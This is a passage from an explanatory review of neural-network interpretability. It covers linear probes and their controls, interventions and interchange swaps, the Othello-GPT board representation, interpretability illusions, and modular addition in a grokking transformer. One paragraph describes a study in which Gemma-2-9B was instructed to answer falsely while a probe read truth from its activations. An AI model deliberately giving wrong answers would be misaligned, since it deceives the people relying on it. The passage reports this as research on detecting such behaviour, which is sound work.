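| Variable | Linear probe | Small nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

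The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The nonlinear probe scored barely higher than the linear one, so nearly all the information about place and time in the activations can be recovered with a weighted sum.

### What each control rules out

A probe on the raw input shows whether a variable can be read there without the network's computation. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS, a network trained to predict the next frames of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The table gives R² for linear probes.

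| Source of the numbers | Paddle position | Game score | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.999 | 1.000 | −1.31 | −0.48 |
| Untrained network | −1.14 | −1.18 | −1.21 | −1.22 |
| Trained network | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The near-perfect scores for the paddle are not evidence of learning, because the same probe can read the paddle's position from the pixels. The ball is a better candidate for something the network learned, because the probes failed to find it in the pixels. However, the probes were probably overfitting, which may explain part of that failure. When Zhang shuffled the labels, R² was about −0.5, whereas a probe with a strong enough penalty would have predicted the average and scored about 0.

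Comparing the trained network with the untrained one tests whether the architecture alone could account for the result, as it might if the layers are wide. But an untrained network can also scramble information that is plain in the input, as this one did with the paddle. Anyone who made only this comparison would have concluded that IRIS learned to find the paddle.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task randomly gives each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe has to memorise these labels word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy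 on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. The large nonlinear probe does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which may explain that layer's small lead in accuracy.

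*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task hardly resembles language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task, where the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that the activations can't contain the random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe's own learning. But the activations do identify the word, so a probe that reads them well will also find the random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that a probe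 has learned the task on its own.

Control probes trained on random labels are most useful when the labels preserve the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would correct the answer in another run when copied into it. Early activations succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only how far along the reasoning was. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and success. All 50 main probes outperformed the controls.

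### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that the geography in their map could come from the probe's weights rather than from Llama-2. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. A probe could multiply each country's signal by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results, which would give every place in a country the same latitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country missing from the training data, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this share was 7% when the country was in the training data and 16% when it was missing, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the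 right direction relative to the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location, since it might also have signals for groups of countries. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (11.5% against 11.9%).

When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, probes on Llama-2 and every other representation in the comparison did worse than guessing the continent's average position. A probe can still place a missing country by its resemblance to neighbours in the training data, but a missing continent often requires coordinates beyond any in that data. If a model has one consistent coordinate system for the globe, a probe should be able to place both, at least roughly.

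### How much of the map is in the words

Static word embeddings already contain much of this map, as the earlier comparison with Llama-2 showed. Barenholtz also found that, in these embeddings, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. A probe can estimate longitude by combining many such associations that don't individually specify it.

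The simpler explanation fits the results for historical figures even better. Static embeddings of Wikipedia articles predicted the year of death about as well as the smallest Llama-2 model (an R² of 0.80 against 0.82). The figures span almost 3,000 years, so knowing only the right century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within a century, no representation put people in a meaningful order. The vocabulary of each era may therefore be enough to produce an impressive timeline.

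The result for places is more mixed. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, R² for the coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. But a new probe on what remained put places within a country in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.55 from south to north and 0.53 from west to east. Also removing what the static embeddings could predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model encodes something about where a place lies within its country, and these embeddings don't account for all of it, though richer word associations might.

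Later work has extended the finding but has not settled this objection. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They subtracted the lists for late texts from those for early ones to get a direction, then ordered the other texts along it. This recovered a fairly accurate chronology of American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019. The method required no trained probe and no access to the models' internals. But speeches from the same years also share topics and names, so the order could come from vocabulary.

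One way to separate correlated variables is to reverse the probe and predict the activations from the variables. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this with a list of variables, then dropped one and measured how much worse the prediction became. If dropping grammatical labels makes no difference while word identity is still on the list, the labels add nothing beyond word identity. In their experiments, grammar and word identity each contributed separately. The method also helps compare how much different variables influence the activations, which the accuracy of ordinary probes doesn't measure. Probes on a speech network identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the speaker doesn't necessarily have more influence.

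### Variables that a network may not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the variable can be decoded from the network. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that Llama-2 also uses such a variable. They set a neuron whose activity tracked release dates to different values, and the model changed its prediction of the decade for a song, a film and a book. This shows the neuron can affect dates in three examples, but not that the model uses an internal timeline.

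Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested more directly whether a network uses such variables. Hierarchical Reasoning Models are small networks that solve grid puzzles by repeatedly revising two sets of activations, a slow state and a fast state. Linear probes on the slow state predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule (88.3% accuracy), whether the route through a maze was valid (95.7%), and whether a cell had changed colour in an abstraction puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 (97.2%). Accuracy on a yes-or-no variable means little unless we know how often the answer is yes. If 88% of cells obeyed the row rule, a probe that always answered "no violation" would score 88%.

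The researchers then removed what the probes were reading. If z is the list of activations and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

z ← z − (zᵀŵ)ŵ.

For example, with two units, let z = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). The product zᵀŵ is 2, so subtracting 2ŵ from z leaves activations of (0.8, −0.6), and a probe along ŵ now reads 0. Removing directions this way had little effect on Sudoku and mazes, about as much as removing random directions, but removing the entire slow state at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 points. The team didn't try removing probe directions on the abstraction puzzles.

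In the mazes, probes could read the route's validity from both the fast and the slow state, and slightly better from the slow one. But inserting the fast state from a different maze, from the fourth step onward, cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points, while inserting the slow state from a different maze had little effect until the last step. Judging by probe accuracy alone would therefore have identified the wrong state as the main influence on the route.

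Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. Their evidence supports this well for the directions, but less well for the variables. Removing one direction may not remove the variable, since the network may hold the same information in other combinations of units. A stricter test would keep removing directions until no new probe could read the variable. It is also quite possible that the network never needed the variable. The current digits determine which cells break a rule, so a probe can work this out even if the network improves its solution in some other way.

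The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, only slightly more than the 3.40 points lost by removing 50 random ones. The computation seems to be spread across many features, or else this dictionary divides it up badly.

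In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a small overlap between what a probe reads and what affects a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B, a language model from 2024, to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, and studied a probe that reads truth from its activations. They ranked the features from a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

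| Features removed | Answers that changed, main test | Answers that changed, held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's list only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

Removing the shared features had the largest effect, as expected, since the team chose them partly for their influence on the answer. Many features that matter to the probe matter much less to the model, which is a more useful result. These features still have some effect, though, and the gap was fairly small on held-out statements. When the team selected features by how active they were as well as how well they matched the probe, the selected features changed 17.6% of answers. Some of the mismatch therefore came from reading the probe's weights without looking at the activations they multiply.

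### Which claims the evidence supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
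| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: for one harmful answer, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. By this standard, the accuracy of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes is evidence of association, but their title, "Language Models Represent Space and Time", makes a stronger claim. Li and colleagues' basic definition of a model, however, requires only that the state can be read from the network. The disagreement matters little as long as researchers say which test they used to justify the word "represents".

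Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one change, but it is harder to know that the change altered only the intended variable, such as refusal. They add that several explanations may fit all the evidence equally well. If every text that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, a researcher cannot tell from any amount of such text whether a direction in the activations represents sentiment or topic.

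### When a probe fails

A low probe score is just as easy to misread. Suppose a network compares torques perfectly but stores only the logarithm of each one, which it gets by adding the logarithms of weight and distance. With one to five weights on one of five pegs, a linear probe for torque on these activations reaches an R² of only 0.85. The same probe on the raw weights and distances reaches 0.90, so the network would seem to have learned nothing. A probe for the logarithm of the torque would score 1. A researcher who looks for forces in an orbit network could make the same kind of mistake if the network represents ellipses.

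Probe results depend on the layer as well. Zhang also probed DIAMOND, a Breakout network that compresses each frame to a narrow middle layer and then expands it again. A linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position from the middle layer with an R² of 0.81. At a later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the position was still encoded there, but not in a form that a weighted sum could recover well.

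A probe's accuracy depends partly on which token's activations it reads. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the dates of headlines noticeably better when they added a full stop and read the activations there instead of at the last word. Putting random tokens in front of a name also made the probes less accurate.

A probe may also miss fine detail because coarse differences dominate its score. Barenholtz's original probe on Llama-2 ordered places within a country with correlations of only 0.35 and 0.23. With the same activations, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53 after the country signal was removed.

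A researcher can guard against a false negative by trying several codings, layers and tokens, and by checking that the same probe finds a variable known to be present. But each extra attempt makes a chance success more likely, and a more flexible probe is more likely to learn the task by itself. The researcher therefore needs to test the final choice on fresh cases, with its own controls. If the result is still negative, the network's behaviour can help to interpret it. When no probe can find the torque, for example, the researcher has more reason to suspect the probe if the network handles every new arrangement that depends on torque than if it fails those arrangements.

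## Changing a variable inside a network

To test whether a network uses a variable that a probe can read, a researcher can change only the activations that seem to carry it, keep the input the same, and run the rest of the network. If the network uses the variable, its new output should be right for the changed value, even if it is wrong for the actual input.

On the balance beam, for example, if the left torque is 6 and the right torque is 10, changing the network's internal value for the left torque to 12 should reverse its answer. Changing it to 10 should produce "balance", and changing it to 8 should leave the answer the same. The prediction has to be this exact because damage to almost any part of a network can change its output.

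### Removing, steering and swapping

Suppose a network adds three small numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. Given 1, 2 and 4, it would compute 3 and then 7. She has found some activations that may encode the first sum.

She could remove the sum by setting it to zero, and the output should then fall to 4. In larger networks, nobody can predict the output as exactly, so removing activations shows at most that the network depends on something in them.

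She could also steer the sum, for example by raising it by 2, which should raise the output to 9. Radford and colleagues steered their network when they fixed its sentiment neuron at 1 or −1. Steering tests the direction of an effect, but the researcher has to decide how large a change to make.

Or she could swap in a value from another input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. She runs the network on 5, 3 and 6, where the first sum is 8 and the total is 14. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 4 again, but replaces the activations she is testing with those from the run on 5, 3 and 6. If they carry the first sum, the output should be 8 + 4 = 12, which isn't the correct total for either input. Each rival hypothesis predicts a different output for this pair of inputs.

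| What the copied activations carry | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 7 |
| The second number only | 8 |
| The third number only | 9 |
| The first number only | 11 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 |
| The total | 14 |

She would repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the output matches the prediction. If the output nearly always matches, the two-step procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network and have the same effects as those parts.

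A variable may lie along a direction that runs across many units, and a researcher can swap only the part of the activations along that direction. Allowing such swaps makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a layer holds only the three numbers, and the network adds them all in the next step. Swapping the sum of the first two would change 1 and 2 to 3.5 and 4.5, and the output would be 12 again. The output depends on that sum, but the network had not computed it at that layer. A successful swap is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned a model.

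### A network that never sees the board

The most closely studied case is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, the only way to tell from a list of moves which discs are black is to work through the game.

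Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears the moves but can't see the board.

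On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since another network trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Small nonlinear probes did this well, although linear ones did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer.

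| Study | Probe | Labels | Squares wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear, on an untrained network | Black, white, empty | 25.4% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can't multiply two variables, whether they are weight and distance or a disc's owner and the player to move. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a weighted sum can't compute. Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" suits the network because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

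### Editing one disc

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square switched to the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at several consecutive layers, because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one of their examples, the next layer restored the disc to its original colour.

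They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but made a much simpler edit. They added a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which pushed a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty".

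| Edit | Study | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, board reachable in legal play | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, board unreachable | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Make an occupied square empty | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

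An illegal move on the list always displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors means that at most 6 cases in 100 contained any mistake. The unreachable boards are especially good evidence. No game in the training data could have led to one, so the network can't have been recalling which moves usually follow.

The edits also had specific effects. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's most probable move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were nearly always those that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves experts prefer.

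The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer where the network's legal moves first came out right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and more often so towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still worked in this part of the game, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules. This is strong evidence of a causal model, but not of a causally complete one.

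### Larger models and other variables

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including three with about seven billion parameters each. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

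Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game alike. They looked for a linear function that turned one model's last-layer activations into another's, then measured how closely the two sets matched. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs of models. They regard this as stronger evidence that language models learn the board than the earlier probes provided.

That seems too generous. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games, and when those games were random, the models still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time. The last layer also has to encode which moves are likely, so two models could match closely there without either of them representing the board. Their results do show that learning to play legally isn't limited to one small network, but they made no interventions, so the case for an internal board still rests mainly on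 the edits of 2022 and 2023.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for representations of the game's rules, as well as the board position, in Othello-GPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no disc, and moving out of turn. Without an edit to the network's activations, this result shows only that the violations can be decoded from them.

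### A board built from heuristics

A person can follow a game by updating the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it computes the board after move 20 in its late layers, and its early layers can't use that result for move 21. The network has eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take 60, one for each move in the longest game.

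Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that the network uses a "bag of heuristics" instead. For example, one unit in the second layer becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is usually right, because every move must trap at least one opposing disc, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong. The unit does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the network needs other units there. Hundreds of units in later layers each respond to arrangements that make one particular move legal. The analysis could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure.

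Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one, as if the networks had recovered just enough of the board to determine which moves could come next.

Their test of inductive bias supports the same conclusion. Training on games left the transformer's score for respecting the state of the board almost unchanged (0.71 without it, 0.70 with it) and lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. All five kinds of network were worse at telling apart boards that allow the same moves than boards that allow different ones.

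### Whether the findings conflict

The evidence for heuristics is compatible with the results of editing the board. The edits show that the network's moves depend on an internal board, and the 2024 analysis is about how the network computes that board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. A collection of heuristics could carry out both steps. The heuristics would contradict only the claim that the network had found a short general rule for trapping discs.

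The wrong boards are harder to reconcile with probes that classify 99.6% of squares correctly. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies count errors differently. If each of 64 squares independently has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, the whole board is right only 77% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure may be higher, but a network can still score very well on individual squares and noticeably worse on whole boards.

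The networks also differed. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the wrong boards with Mamba networks, which have a different architecture from Othello-GPT. They report that about 90% of the networks' top predictions are legal moves in one passage and nearly 100% in another, so it isn't clear that their networks played as well as Othello-GPT. Fine-tuning can also change what a network represents.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained a transformer on random games and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Probes decoded the first group more accurately at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

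They then measured which parts of the training signal had led the network to represent each group of squares. The signal from predicting the next move helped only with squares that affected that move. The other squares benefited from two indirect signals. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter ten moves later, and the network can then draw on activations it computed earlier. The network also uses the same parameters at every turn, so a computation it learns for turns when a square matters also runs at other turns. These signals explain why the network represents the whole board, but represents squares less reliably when they don't affect the next move.

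The disagreement is mostly about which claim is at issue. There is very good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, in a form that can be read out and that controls its next move, but much less reason to think that such networks represent every square equally accurately in a form they can use for any new task. The fine-tuning results are better evidence than the edits of whether the network could learn to count black discs from a few examples.

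### Edits that create a state the network never enters

An edit can push activations outside their normal range. If the three numbers in the addition example are each between 1 and 9, the sum of the first two is never less than 2. Setting that sum to zero creates a state that no input produces and that the later layers were not trained to handle. A wrong output might then result from the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of the sum. Replacing the sum with its average, or with its value from another input, avoids this problem.

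Swaps can also mislead, because a swap along a direction can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input x unchanged.

| Unit | Value | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | x | None |
| Second | Always 0 | Twice its value |
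| Third | x | Its value |

For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the part of the activations along the direction halfway between the first two units with the matching part from the run on 5. This raises the first two units by 2 each, so the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

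The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but normally stays constant. The swap used the variation in the first unit to change the second, so she saw the same result as if the direction carried x to the output. Checking the size of the edit wouldn't reveal this, because the edit moved the activations only half as far as the real difference between the two inputs.

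Swapping the first two units completely would reveal it, because the second unit is 0 for both inputs and the output would stay at 1. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model choosing between two names to complete a sentence. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole component had little effect (−8% on the same measure). The comparison isn't a perfect test, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than swapping everything at the same place.

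Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend further checks. A researcher can isolate the part of the direction that later layers can read and swap only that part. In the example, this is the second unit, and swapping it has no effect. She can also measure how much the readable part varies over ordinary inputs. If it hardly varies, the network can't be using it to distinguish those inputs.

Others have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that some departures from normal activations are harmless because they don't change the network's behaviour. Not every edit along a direction is an illusion, either. But an effect that depends on a dormant route can't support the claim that a network uses a variable on ordinary inputs.

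The Othello edits steer activations rather than swap them, so this example doesn't apply directly, but they raise the same worry. For boards that legal play can reach, a researcher could run the network on a real game that leads to the edited board and compare the two sets of activations. If they differ greatly along directions that affect the output, the edit may have worked through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Unreachable boards are good evidence against memory because no legal game produces them, but for the same reason this comparison isn't possible, which makes those edits harder to check.

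Interventions can also fail even when the network uses the variable. If Li and colleagues had edited only one layer, the later layers might have restored the original disc, making it seem that the network did not use the board.

### When any algorithm fits any network

To change a variable, a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the variable's values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. We would then learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

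In the balance beam task, an unrestricted map can compute the torque even if the network layer it reads does not. Suppose the first layer only copies the weight and distance on each side. With a weight of 3 on peg 2, the map can multiply the two numbers to give a torque of 6. To set the torque to 12, it can change the distance from 2 to 4. If the rest of the network predicts the beam correctly, its answer will change as the hypothesis requires, although the first layer does not multiply weight by distance. Another map could read and edit the weights' centre of gravity at the same layer, and it would also pass.

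The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can't multiply their inputs together. Sutter and colleagues accept that this makes the test informative but argue that it depends on an assumption about how networks encode information. If the assumption is wrong, the test will miss variables that the network uses. But a researcher who allows more complicated maps has no principled way to limit their complexity.

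This is a serious objection to claiming that a network implements an algorithm just because some map exists. It applies less to a particular experiment, where a researcher can take the same precautions as with a probe and also try to fit a rival algorithm. If the rival fits equally well, the original match is weak evidence that the network implements the original algorithm.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the researcher trained the map to do. A map trained to make swaps succeed may produce the desired output by any route. Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, without using the network's predicted moves, so the success of the edits was a separate test. Nanda and colleagues strengthened the case by adding a fixed direction, which gives the map almost no capacity to compute the legal moves by itself.

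### Getting the next twelve steps right

An edit can produce the right next output without putting the network in the right state. Suppose a network predicts the position of a disc that is at 10 and moves 1 unit per step. A researcher wants to change its velocity to 3, so the next positions should be 13, 16 and 19. If her edit affects only the next prediction, the network will predict 13, then 12 and 13, the positions for the original velocity. A test that checked only the first step would count this edit as a success.

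In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) require the whole predicted trajectory to be correct. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a list of 192 numbers from one step to the next, to predict how two discs move and collide in a closed arena. Because a simulator produced the data, they could calculate exactly what would have happened if one disc had suddenly changed velocity.

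They compared the 192 numbers with and without such changes and looked for a few directions that captured the difference. They fitted a formula that calculates how far to move along each direction, given the discs' current state and the desired change. At test time, they edited the network once and let it run for 12 steps with no new observations. The predicted motion had to match the simulator's, and anything the new velocity should not affect had to stay the same. They also compared the result with those from making no edit, random edits and edits meant for a different change.

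The team needed at least four directions to meet all their criteria for changing one component of a disc's velocity. The procedure also passed their replication test, which required success on at least two of three newly trained networks. The same four directions worked for changing both components, although the team had fitted the formula only to changes to one component. But edits to a disc's position failed the checks for unwanted effects, so the result supports a claim about velocity, not about the network's whole state.

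Liu and Chen describe the directions as a way to influence the network's state, because the effect of an edit quickly spread to the rest of the 192 numbers. They don't claim that the network stores the motion in only four. The network's training also gave some reason to expect the edits to work, since it included sudden changes of velocity. Editing a network trained only on undisturbed motion would be a harder test.

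Othello-GPT would need a different version of the test. It works out its internal board again from the list of moves at every turn, so a single edit would probably disappear after one move, even though the board controls that move. A researcher could instead repeat the edit at every turn, updating the altered board after each move, and check whether a dozen successive moves are legal on it.

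## Tracing the whole computation

Changing one variable inside a network can show that the network uses it, but leaves most of the computation unexplained. Arithmetic is a good subject for a fuller explanation because researchers can compare the network's steps with known correct procedures.

The most complete explanations cover small networks that add modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

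### Adding by turning around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 5 comes after 4.

The network learned to place the numbers at equal intervals around circles, where adding a number means turning by its angle. Modulo 7, each step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2.

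The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. It can combine two angles with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09 = 0.97 (after rounding), which are the coordinates of 2.

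The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point it has computed. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle don't score much less. A second circle, on which each step is two sevenths of a turn, better separates the right answer from those neighbours.

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
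|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, and the right one would score 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles with different steps. If it weighted them equally, the closest wrong answer would total 2.59, compared with 5 for the right one.

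### Memorising first and generalising later

The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other 70% of sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set. It then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

To find out what was happening in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues also measured the network's error using only the part of the output that came from the five circles, to see how well the circles worked alone. For a second measure, they removed that part and calculated the error on the training sums, to see how much the network still relied on memory.

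| Passes through the training set | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles took over from memory on the training sums, while accuracy on new sums stayed low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped |

The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters during training. The circles can be computed with smaller parameters than the memorised answers require, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

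After 9,000 passes, the network already had most of a general procedure in place, but its accuracy was perfect on sums it had already seen and poor on new ones. A tester would naturally have concluded from those scores that it had only memorised.

### How the team confirmed the procedure

Circles in the activations would show only that the numbers' positions could be decoded. Nanda and colleagues also compared the later stages of the network with the formulas. According to the formulas, ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle, should encode the position of the sum. The formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. The team then replaced or removed parts of the computation.

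| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with fitted formulas | Rises by 3%, with no loss of accuracy |
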